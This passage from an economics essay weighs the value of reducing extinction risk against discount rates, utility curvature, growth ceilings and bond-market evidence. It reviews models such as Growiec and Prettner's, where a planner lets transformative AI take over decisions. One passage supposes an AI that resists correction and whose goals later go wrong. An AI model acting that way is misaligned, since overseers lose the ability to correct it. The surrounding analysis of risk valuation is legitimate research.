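When θ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, so slowly that extinction is eventually certain. When θ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the planner's willingness to pay for safety, and the hazard settles at a constant level. The model's support for the time of perils is therefore only as strong as the evidence that θ is above 1.

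The discount rate ρ affects the hazard through F, which cannot exceed 1/(ρ(θ − 1)) when θ is above 1. A more patient planner values the future more and buys more safety. In an example with θ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2, halving ρ eventually cuts the hazard by about 43% at any given level of technology. If θ is above 1 and growth continues, even an impatient planner eventually makes the world safe, but later and after people have run more risk.

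Trammell and Aschenbrenner run the model with those values, a ρ of 2% and 2% growth. They set the hazard at about 0.1% today, the same as Stern's figure. It rises to a little under 0.2% around 2049 and then declines. In this run, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving all risks of its own making from now on.

In this simulation the planner spends nothing on safety until about 2049, but only because the formula limits the effect of the first dollar of protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a small change to the formula would make the planner start earlier without changing the long-run result. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on safety today.

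#### When faster growth lowers the total risk

The total risk is the yearly hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster growth means less time at each level, so it lowers the total even if it raises the hazard in the short run. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would skip a decade with a hazard slightly above 0.1% a year and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping growth would keep the hazard at its present level forever, which would make extinction certain eventually.

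If technology improved only in proportion to a power of time, that power would have to be greater than five, using the simulation's values, for humanity to have any chance of lasting forever. Linear progress would not be enough. Optimism about safety therefore depends on the same long-run growth that makes the total value of the future hard to estimate.

Faster growth can also raise the total risk, for several reasons:

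- **Safety may not keep up.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves on a schedule of its own, and the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows more slowly than t, humanity may survive. If it grows faster than t, extinction is certain. This could describe AI if research on control takes a fixed number of years however quickly AI systems improve.
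- **Utility may not be curved enough.** When θ is below 1, extinction is certain either way, and faster growth can bring it sooner.
- **Running many experiments at once may be more dangerous than running them one after another.** If each experiment carries a fixed risk, as in the Jones model of AI, speeding them up leaves the total unchanged. If doing them together adds to the danger, speed raises the total.

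Policy can weaken this last effect, since some precautions cover many experiments for the same price. Monitoring wastewater, for instance, protects against new diseases from every laboratory at once. Equipment that each laboratory must buy separately lacks this advantage, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the advantage.

In the 2025 version, growth has a safest rate. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business site, this rate is finite if experiments are more dangerous when people run them together, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. The abstract by Trammell and Aschenbrenner adds that it "may easily be high". 2PM goes too far in taking this as a general argument for faster growth, because the finding depends on how risky the transitions are, and growing faster than the safest rate adds to the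 danger.

The rewritten model answers Thorstad's first objection, because the hazard now depends directly on technology, and better technology raises it if people keep consuming the same share of what they could. It does not answer the objection about ideal policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result, and cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal. The model also assumes that a society can always make itself safer by giving up output. This is plausible when a government can ban a dangerous product, but less so when one company or country can build a dangerous AI system while everyone else abstains.

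### What this implies for a one-off risk from AI

Building AI that outperforms people at most tasks may pose a transition risk, which humanity faces only once. If safety work makes this transition less dangerous and changes nothing else, its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future after the transition. The value of that future depends on the other dangers humanity would still face.

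The table applies this to the $1 billion programme, which cuts the one-off risk by one in ten million, and assumes constant welfare and population. The fourth row uses the survival chance from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. With no time preference, a 65% chance of lasting for ever would make the total infinite, so the row also includes a one-in-870,000 yearly risk from natural dangers, an upper estimate they cite.

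| Other dangers | Expected years | Ratio with no time preference | Ratio with ρ at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% per century for ever | 448 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% a year for ever | 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 20% per century for two centuries, then 0.01% | 640,000 | 6,400 | 0.8 |
| Rising and then falling, as in the simulation | 570,000 | 5,700 | 0.9 |
| 0.01% per century from the start | 1 million | 10,000 | 1.0 |

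With no time preference, the result varies by a factor of more than 2,000, so the case for AI safety depends heavily on beliefs about dangers unrelated to AI. At a ρ of 1%, those beliefs hardly matter, because the planner gives little weight to the centuries in which the rows differ.

A higher one-off risk from AI makes reducing that risk more valuable, while higher risks from other dangers make it less valuable. Suppose a project removes a tenth of the AI risk, and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, so the expected future after the transition is 1,000 years. If the AI risk is 10%, the project is worth 1% of 1,000 years, or ten years. If the AI risk is 1%, it is worth one year. Thorstad's cancellation doesn't occur in this case because a one-off risk does not shorten the future beyond the transition. It does occur if AI stays dangerous. With a 10% risk from AI in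 every century and no other dangers, the future is worth about 950 years, and work that affects only the first century is again worth at most one century.

Aligned AI might also reduce the other dangers, for example by detecting new diseases early. This would move humanity from the upper rows of the table towards the last row and make a safe transition far more valuable. Jeremy Gillen made this point in a comment on Harris's *Summary*. titotal replied that bringing every risk close to zero for the rest of time is wishful thinking, and that permanently halving a 20% risk would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine.

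Whether AI would end the background hazard also affects whether it is worth delaying AI to make it safer. If safe AI would end a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about a 1% chance of extinction from other causes, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the AI risk by more than about one percentage point. If AI would leave the background hazard unchanged, people face that hazard whether or not they wait, so any reduction in the AI risk makes survival more likely.

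## How fast and for how long the economy could grow

Calculations that give the future infinite value assume both a rate of economic growth and that growth continues at that rate for ever, though analysts often treat these as one assumption. Growth of 10% a year for 30 years and growth of 2% a year for 144 years both make people about 17 times richer. If growth then stops and the discount rate stays above zero, the value of the future is finite in both cases.

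### Forecasts of the growth rate

Rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for generations. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, uses that rate for countries at the technological frontier. He checked it against US growth up to 2020 and found 2.5% a year over the previous 20 years, 2.2% over ten and 2.05% over five. These figures include population growth, so growth per person was lower. The median forecast among experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues was 1.6% a year per person.

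Growiec and Prettner wrote in April 2026 that AI had yet to transform the economy. Growth figures from this early period are a poor guide to later growth. Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI it runs never makes anyone more productive, so fast growth during a construction boom is weak evidence for a later growth explosion. Slow productivity growth is also weak evidence against one, because the models that predict very fast growth mostly expect it only after machines can do all the work. Growiec and Prettner also describe a transition in which productivity may stagnate or fall while companies reorganise.

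Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less. The argument for very fast growth is that if machines could do every job, more machines would also make up for the missing people, and output could grow as fast as the stock of machines. Growiec and Prettner expect growth to rise towards the rate at which computing power has historically grown, 20–30% a year. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, count AI as transformative in the good sense if it pushes world growth above 30% a year. The economist Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), gives a lower figure, with growth rising from 2% to 11%.

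Most economists have expected less. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 64% of European economists said AI would raise world growth to 4–6% over the next decade, although many of them added that they expected a smaller rise. The other 36% expected no change.

Much of the disagreement concerns bottlenecks, which are essential tasks that machines cannot do. Suppose AI does 90% of all work at no cost and people must do the rest. Moving every worker into the remaining 10% would raise output at most tenfold, a limit that growth of 30% a year would reach in under nine years. If AI does 99% of the work, the limit is a hundredfold increase, which the same growth would reach in under 18 years. Bottlenecks can therefore end fast growth soon after it begins, even if AI is extremely good at everything else.

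Growiec and Prettner answer that growth can continue through investment alone if machines are close enough substitutes for people, even if they are not perfect ones. They also list physical bottlenecks, such as energy supply, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation, but assume that enough investment will overcome them. That assumption is reasonable for a few decades of growth, but not for thousands of years.

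### Why exponential growth has to stop

Karnofsky calculates how long 2% growth could last:

1. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years.
2. After 8,200 years it is about 3 × 10^70 times its present size.
3. A high estimate of the galaxy's mass, divided by the mass of a hydrogen atom, gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms.
4. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies as large as today's entire world economy.

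The economy could not draw on other galaxies within 8,200 years, because the Milky Way is about 129,000 light-years across and nobody could leave it in that time. Faster growth would reach the same limit sooner.

| Growth rate | Years until there is one present-day world economy per atom |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8,100 |
| 10% | 1,700 |
| 30% | 610 |
| 100% | 230 |

Growth would reach the limit on energy earlier. The blog Do the Math covers a scenario in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. The Earth receives as much solar energy in an hour as people use in a year, so after about 400 years of growth at that rate, people would be using as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the planet provides. Karnofsky reads the blog's figures as implying that they would need the sun's whole output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

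Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, responds to readers who objected that people can create more value without using more material. The objection is partly right, since a modern physics textbook contains far more useful information than an ancient one and takes no more paper. But to keep 2% growth going, such improvements would have to continue for thousands of years after the supply of matter and energy stopped growing. Karnofsky can imagine this but does not expect it.

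### An infinite total with a ceiling on growth

Take the earlier example in which the curvature of utility, θ, is 0.7, ρ + m is 1%, population is steady and the constant ū is zero. If consumption grows by 4% a year, welfare grows by 1.2%, which is faster than the 1% discount, so the value of the future is infinite. Now suppose that consumption per person stops growing once it reaches K times its present level. At growth rate g, this takes T = ln(K)/g years. The value of the future, in present years, becomes:

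> V = (e^(aT) − 1)/a + e^(aT)/d

Here a is the gap between welfare growth and the discount rate while the economy is growing (0.2% in this case), and d is the discount rate once growth has stopped. The first term covers the years of growth and the second covers all the time after that.

The table uses four ceilings on consumption. If consumption rose in proportion to energy use, a ceiling of 10^4 would roughly match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and a ceiling of 10^14 would roughly match the sun's total output. The last ceiling is one present-day world economy per atom.

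| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's consumption | 4% growth, then d = 1% | 4% growth, then d = 0.1% | 30% growth, then d = 1% | 30% growth, then d = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 255 | 1,390 | 372 | 3,450 |
| 10^4 | 451 | 1,880 | 1,300 | 11,800 |
| 10^14 | 2,510 | 7,020 | 609,000 | 5.5 million |
| 5.4 × 10^69 | 1.8 million | 4.6 million | 4.4 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^21 |

Every entry would be infinite without the ceiling. With it, the hypothetical $1 billion programme has a benefit-cost ratio between 2.6 and 4 × 10^19. Someone who doesn't know where growth will stop still knows little about the size of the total.

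If the ceiling is low, the growth rate matters much less than the debate about AI suggests. Even an instant hundredfold jump in consumption gives a V of 398, against 372 for 30% growth and 255 for 4%. The years after growth stops matter more. Cutting the discount rate for those years from 1% to 0.1%, for example because a mature civilisation faces fewer dangers, raises V from 372 to 3,450. The height of the ceiling matters this much only because θ is below 1. At higher values of θ, extra consumption adds much less to welfare.

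### Settling other stars

If a civilisation settled other stars, the ceiling on its economy would keep rising, but only as fast as its ships could travel. The number of stars within reach would grow with the cube of time, as in the fastest of Thorstad's patterns. Any exponential eventually outgrows a cube, so a constant discount or hazard rate, however low, would eventually outweigh this growth.

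In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses this fact to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work on preventing extinction would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which people start settling the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. In this scenario, each settled star supports 300 million people, and the Earth continues to support six billion.

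Tarsney deliberately chooses a pessimistic estimate of how much a million dollars would raise humanity's chance of survival. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, the chance would rise by one percentage point. That would take about 10^16 hours of work. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety is 500,000 times higher per dollar.

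He then lets r stand for the yearly chance of an event that cancels the benefit. Humanity might die out after all, or another intelligent species might have appeared and taken its place anyway. The benefit from settled stars is proportional to t³ in year t, and the chance that it has lasted until then is e^(−rt). Adding up all years gives:

> ∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴

The result is finite for every r above zero, but halving r multiplies it by 16, and dividing r by ten multiplies it by 10,000. The formula is exact only while settlement stays inside the Milky Way, because stars are much sparser outside it. The next table gives Tarsney's results, with the health programmes' benefit counted as 1.

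| Yearly chance of a cancelling event (r) | Value if people settle the galaxy | Value if people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.5 × 10^11 | 1.2 |

If people settle other star systems, preventing extinction is the better use of the money when r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. If people never leave the solar system, r must be below about one in 80 million a year for the same to hold. Tarsney doubts that a civilisation confined to one star system could be that safe.

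These thresholds rise a lot if each dollar reduces extinction risk more. The hypothetical $1 billion programme lowers the risk by one in 10 billion for each million dollars, which is 5,000 times Tarsney's figure. At that rate, work to reduce extinction risk beats the health programmes if r is below about 0.12% a year, just above Stern's 0.1%. If the solar system also came to support 100 times as much welfare as today, Tarsney calculates that the threshold would be 0.6% a year, even without settlement beyond the solar system.

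The number of people per star matters even more. Tarsney mentions Bostrom's estimate that a computer drawing on all of an average star's energy could run 10^25 happy simulated lives at a time. With that number in place of 300 million, preventing extinction has about a billion times the expected value of the alternative, even when r is 1% a year. So the conclusion depends on r and on whether simulated minds are possible and have welfare.

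Tarsney gives all generations equal weight. Adding pure time preference of 1% a year would push the effective rate above 1%, where, on his main assumptions, work on extinction is worth about a millionth as much as the health programmes. That figure leaves out the discount for the thousand years before settlement begins, which would lower it further.

Nearly all the value also arrives within a period that is short by astronomical standards. The yearly benefit peaks after about 3/r years. If r is one in 100,000, the peak comes after 300,000 years, and 99% of the value arrives within about a million years.

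### Expected growth and interest rates

Bond prices provide a check on growth forecasts for the next few decades. In the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + θg + m, faster growth (g) raises the discount rate (r) because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. A higher chance of extinction (m) also raises it, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. In a 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to bring either outcome soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away, or else that investors were badly underestimating it.

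A later paper by Chow and colleagues tests whether growth and real interest rates move together. They compare yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and find that higher yields came before faster growth. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and also tested whether real rates respond to news about valuable patents. They acknowledge that the comparison of yields with later growth shows only a correlation and that its data points overlap. The evidence comes from periods of ordinary growth, so applying it to growth of 30% a year is a large extrapolation.

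Low bond yields are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within the decade, but even if the theory is right, they are weak evidence that investors rule it out. Suppose ρ + m is 1%, θ is 1 and investors expect 2% growth, so the real rate is 3%. If they became certain that growth would jump to 30% in five years, a ten-year bond would have to yield 17%. If they thought there was a one-in-ten chance of this, it would yield only 3.8%.

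Several economists dispute the theory that transformative AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If AI made it possible to buy a cure for ageing, for instance, people might save more because they would want more money in the future.

Two models by Maresca give opposite results for interest rates. In the first (Maresca 2025), households expect their share of the gains from AI to depend on how much wealth they own when it arrives, so they compete to accumulate it. This could push one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. In the 2026 model with 11% growth, the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026),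 AI in such a model can shift wealth to people who own risky assets and leave the households that set the price of safe bonds expecting to consume less.

Andrews and Farboodi's own evidence also complicates the simple theory. They studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if faster AI progress meant faster growth or a greater danger of extinction.

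In a standard model with θ at 2, the average fall implies that investors lowered either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations compatible with faster growth. Rich households may save much of what they gain from AI and put it into safe bonds, or AI may improve the government's finances, making its debt less risky. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

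Real rates have risen a good deal since Chow and colleagues wrote. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds averaged 2.04% in May and 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). It was 2.95% in early December, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported that by August real yields in the major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade.

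Expectations of growth from AI probably explain only a small part of this. Strategists at the bank ING, quoted in The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and think inflation and government deficits matter more. If expected growth also caused a fifth of the rise in the real yield since May, it would have added about 0.2 percentage points. With θ at 1, investors would have raised their growth forecast by the same 0.2 points, far short of 30%.

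Even that may be too much. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks argues from data on US saving and investment that the budget deficit is the main cause of high yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he points out that long-term yields hardly moved in early November, when investors sold AI shares heavily because they feared tighter rules on data centres. If AI had been holding yields up, they should have fallen. A single week is a short test, but it counts against both the growth explanation and the idea that AI companies' borrowing has driven up rates.

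The reason interest rates rise matters to anyone who, like Nordhaus, takes a discount rate from the market. If rates rise because people expect to be richer, a future dollar is worth less, but a future life is not. A rise caused by government borrowing has no bearing on how much humanity's survival is worth.

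## How the declining value of extra consumption changes the answer

How much risk a society should accept for very fast growth depends on the curvature of utility, θ, because a higher θ makes extra wealth worth less to people who are already rich. Growiec and Prettner vary θ, pure time preference (ρ) and AI-driven growth together to study this tradeoff.

### The planner's choice

Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who wants the best outcome for humanity. If the planner keeps people in charge, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever and AI cannot cause extinction. The planner can instead build transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, and let it take over the main decisions. Growth then rises to between 5% and 40% a year. Growiec and Prettner assume fast growth requires a takeover because human decision-makers would slow down an otherwise automated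 economy. If the AI's goals match human welfare, people enjoy the growth for ever. Otherwise, everyone dies at once and welfare is zero from then on.

Let W₀ be total discounted welfare without the takeover, W_A the total with safe AI, and p the chance of extinction. Building the AI is worth (1 − p) × W_A, so the planner goes ahead if:

> p < 1 − W₀/W_A

When θ is 1, the total is ln(C₀)/ρ + g/ρ², where C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a C₀ of about 47,000. At a ρ of 3%, the total is 378 without AI and 692 with safe AI and 30% growth. The planner therefore accepts a risk of up to 1 − 378/692, or 45%.

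The table gives the largest immediate extinction risk that the planner accepts in return for 30% growth.

| Curvature θ | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5 and a ρ of 3%, which gives 0.28%. This figure appears once in their text as 0.0028%, but it is 0.28% in their table and later discussion.

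The accepted risk falls sharply above θ = 1 because welfare then has a ceiling. At θ = 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so even unlimited wealth would add less than half a per cent. At θ = 2, they have 99.998%.

Patience has opposite effects when θ is 1 and when it is above 1. When θ is 1, the welfare gain from faster growth keeps increasing, so a planner who gives more weight to later years accepts more risk. As ρ approaches zero, the accepted risk approaches 94%. When θ is above 1, people end up with almost the same welfare with or without AI, and AI only gets them there sooner. Because extinction is permanent, very patient planners accept less risk for this temporary advantage. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population accepts a higher immediate risk, which is true of their results for θ = 1 but mostly not for higher values.

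### Immediate and delayed extinction

Growiec and Prettner also ask how long humanity would have to survive for the planner to accept AI that is certain to eventually cause extinction. The next table starts from their preferred values (θ = 1.5, ρ = 3% and 30% growth) and changes one parameter at a time.

| What changes | Immediate risk accepted | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
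| Nothing | 0.28% | 196 years |
| θ from 1 to 2 | 45% to 0.0012% | 42 to 379 years |
| ρ from 0.2% to 5% | 0.08% to 0.28% | 3,567 to 118 years |
| AI-driven growth from 5% to 40% | 0.11% to 0.30% | 228 to 194 years |

For an immediate risk, θ matters most by far. Raising it from 1 to 2 divides the accepted risk by about 39,000, while varying ρ or growth over its whole range changes it by a factor of three or four. For delayed extinction, ρ matters most. When θ is above 1, certain extinction in T years is about as bad as an immediate extinction risk of e^(−ρT). If ρ is 3% and T is 196 years, that risk is 0.28%, the same as the immediate risk the planner accepts.

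The same discounting applies to an AI that resists correction and whose goals match human welfare at first but later go wrong. If this would cause extinction after 50 years, the planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance of it, over four times the acceptable immediate risk. If AI instead adds a yearly hazard, the planner accepts one that levels off at no more than 1.7% when θ = 1, 0.009% when θ = 1.5 and 0.00004% when θ = 2.

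Growiec and Prettner calculate that if the hazard kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the acceptable hazard would be too close to zero for their numerical method to measure. They slightly overstate this result when they say that the planner would never build AI in that case.

### Infinite totals at a θ of 0.7

With θ below 1, the total is finite only if ρ is greater than (1 − θ)g. At a θ of 0.7, ρ must exceed 0.525% in the future without AI, where growth is 1.75%, and must be much higher in futures with AI. The table gives the threshold for each growth rate and the immediate extinction risk the planner accepts. "TAI" is Growiec and Prettner's abbreviation for transformative AI.

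| AI-driven growth | ρ must exceed | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | not defined | TAI | 40% | 22% |
| 10% | 3% | not defined | TAI | TAI | 56% |
| 20% | 6% | not defined | TAI | TAI | TAI |
| 30% | 9% | not defined | TAI | TAI | TAI |
| 40% | 12% | not defined | TAI | TAI | TAI |

In the "TAI" cells, the future has finite value without AI and infinite value with safe AI. Any chance of infinite value is worth more than a finite value, so the planner builds the AI even if it has a 99.9% chance of killing everyone. In the "not defined" cells, both values are infinite, so the comparison is undefined. Growiec and Prettner say they assume a ρ high enough to keep the value without AI finite, but their lowest ρ is too low for that when θ is 0.7.

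The answer shifts gradually from cautious to absurd as growth rises. With ρ at 5%, the planner accepts a 22% risk for 5% growth and a 56% risk for 10%. By the same formula, the planner would accept an 89% risk for 15% growth, and any risk short of certainty once growth reaches 16.7%.

Where extinction at a later date is certain, some cells are marked "no TAI" because the future without AI has infinite value, while a future that ends has finite value however late the end comes. A planner with a θ of 0.7 and a ρ of 0.2% therefore refuses 30% growth even if extinction would follow only after a billion years. With a ρ of 1%, the same planner accepts it even if extinction would follow after only 36 years. Elsewhere in the paper, "no TAI" can simply mean that the assumed additional risk is more than the planner will accept. At θ = 2, for example, a risk of 0.003% is often already too high.

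### How much a year of life is worth

Part of θ's huge effect comes from how Growiec and Prettner set the level of welfare. In their formula, welfare is zero at subsistence. If today's consumption is 47,000 times subsistence and is at a rich country's level, subsistence costs roughly a dollar a year. People today are then far above the point at which life stops being worth living, so at θ = 2 a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones values it at six years of consumption, based on what Americans pay for safety.

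The next table recalculates the accepted risk with Jones's figure, keeping ρ at 3% and growth at 30%.

| Curvature θ | Value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner, in years of consumption | Risk accepted | Risk accepted if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 8% |

With Jones's figure, θ is still the most important parameter for an immediate risk, but by a much smaller margin. Increasing it from 1 to 2 divides the accepted risk by about seven. At θ = 1.5, increasing ρ from 0.2% to 5% raises the accepted risk from 4% to 16%, and increasing AI-driven growth from 5% to 40% raises it from 7% to 17%. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with θ above 1 should accept almost no risk, but this result depends heavily on the subsistence level they chose. If subsistence cost $700 a year,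 about $2 a day, the accepted risk at θ = 2 would be 0.8%.

A different problem with Jones's figure is that, at θ = 2, it implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, would be better off dead. Córdoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*, show that standard models have this problem whenever economists fit them to the value that people in rich countries place on their lives. These models also predict that people value life more highly relative to income as they get richer, but Córdoba and Ripoll cite evidence for the opposite. Indian factory workers who earned $778 a year in 1990 seemed to value a statistical life at about $1 million, or roughly 1,300 times their income. In the United States, the usual figure of $10 million is 250 times average consumption.

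Estimates from such different labour markets are hard to compare, but this evidence weakens the main reason for caution at high θ, which is that rich people gain little from more wealth and lose a great deal by dying.

### What the planner would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner also assume nobody can stop AI and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the danger. They report results only for θ = 1, because planners with a higher θ would give up almost everything. The table shows the share given up each year when growth is 30%.

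| ρ | To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction | To avoid certain extinction after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 3% | 87% | 92% |
| 5% | 81% | 27% |

When the danger is immediate, raising ρ from 0.2% to 5% lowers the payment by only about a fifth. When extinction comes after 100 years, the same change lowers the payment from nearly all of consumption to about a quarter of it. At a ρ of 5%, welfare a century from now counts 0.7% as much as welfare today.

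Giving up 87% of consumption for ever sounds impossible. But at 30% growth, consumption recovers to its starting level in seven years, so the planner is really accepting a seven-year delay in getting rich. The payments at a ρ of 0.2% are a different matter. To avoid the 10% risk, the planner would cut consumption to about a two-hundredth of subsistence for the first year, which would kill everyone and breaks the model's own rule that consumption must stay above subsistence. (The paper's formula for these payments also measures the loss against the future without AI. The published figures are correct only if the comparison is with safe AI.)

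Growiec and Prettner conclude that even at Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year. Their calculation assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. With a ρ of 3% and 30% growth, the planner would then pay 25%. But these extinction chances apply only after AI has arrived and taken over. In their suggested breakdown of LeCun's estimate, AI has a 50% chance of arriving and then a 1% chance of taking over. Combined with the roughly 2% chance of extinction after a takeover, that makes the overall risk about 0.01%, and the planner would pay about 0.14% of consumption a year. That is still roughly $100 billion at today's world consumption, far more than the $50 million that Growiec and Prettner say was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

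The $100 billion is the most it would be worth paying for complete safety. It shows that spending far more than $50 million could be justified, but because the model doesn't link spending to risk, it doesn't show how much safety the extra money would buy.

Whether to pay for the invented $1 billion programme, which cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten million, depends mainly on ρ, unlike the choice to run the risk for the sake of growth, which depends mainly on θ. With 30% growth and Growiec and Prettner's formula, the programme's benefit-cost ratio at a ρ of 3% is 0.64 if θ is 1 and 0.33 if θ is 2. At a ρ of 0.2%, the ratios are 75 and 5, so the benefits exceed the cost at both values of θ.

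### Growth that never stops

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their model assumes constant growth forever and a constant ρ. The growth assumption matters little when θ is above 1, because people soon get close to the welfare ceiling, but it matters a great deal when θ is 1. With θ at 1, if growth stops once consumption reaches 100 times its present level, with or without AI, the accepted risk for 30% growth falls from 88% to 6% at a ρ of 0.2%, and from 34% to 21% at a ρ of 5%.

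The most alarming figures at θ = 1 therefore depend on centuries of growth that probably cannot happen. If growth has a limit, a planner with θ = 1 still accepts far more risk than Growiec and Prettner's preferred planner, but very patient planners no longer accept the largest gambles.

### One parameter for two attitudes

Growiec and Prettner's other stated limitation is that θ governs both people's attitude to risk and their willingness to let consumption rise or fall over time. People with a high θ are reluctant both to gamble with their income and to save for descendants who will be richer than they are, but the two attitudes need not go together. They add that nobody knows how either relates to caution about extinction. They also note that a few political leaders or company bosses with little fear of catastrophe may make the decision for everyone, and they treat a θ of 1 or less as a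 rough stand-in for this.

Despite this double role, θ adds no special caution about losing everything. The planner maximises expected total welfare, so a 10% chance of extinction is ten times as bad as a 1% chance. θ affects the decision only by changing how much welfare growth adds. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2014) criticises this risk neutrality in climate economics. It presents a model in which the planner dislikes risk to total welfare itself, adjusted to match the same economy as the standard model when pollution carries no risk of collapse. Once pollution could cause a collapse, this planner chose much stricter climate policy than the standard planner, as if the yearly chance of collapse were about 100 times higher.

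Epstein–Zin preferences, named after the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, separate the two attitudes by using one parameter for changes over time and another for risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest them as an extension. Let θ keep the first role and call the second parameter κ. The planner converts each future into the steady level of consumption that would be equally good. At θ = 1.5 and a ρ of 3%, this is 1.67 times today's consumption with 1.75% growth, and 36 times with 30% growth. If extinction counts as zero consumption and κ is below 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to:

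> 1 − (1.67/36)^(1−κ)

Córdoba and Ripoll estimate κ from what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. They get 0.57 when a statistical life is worth $4.5 million, and 0.85 when it is worth about $36 million.

| Curvature θ | κ = 0.57 | κ = 0.85 | κ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 76% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 57% | 25% | 0% |

Separating the two attitudes could make the acceptable risk more than 100 times higher than Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% at θ = 1.5, or reduce it to zero. The higher figure arises at a κ of 0.57 because a life is then worth the same multiple of consumption however rich people become. In the standard model with θ above 1, that multiple keeps rising as people get richer.

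Climate models are similarly sensitive. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), separating the attitudes leaves the best carbon tax unchanged when the future is certain but can change it a lot when the future is risky.

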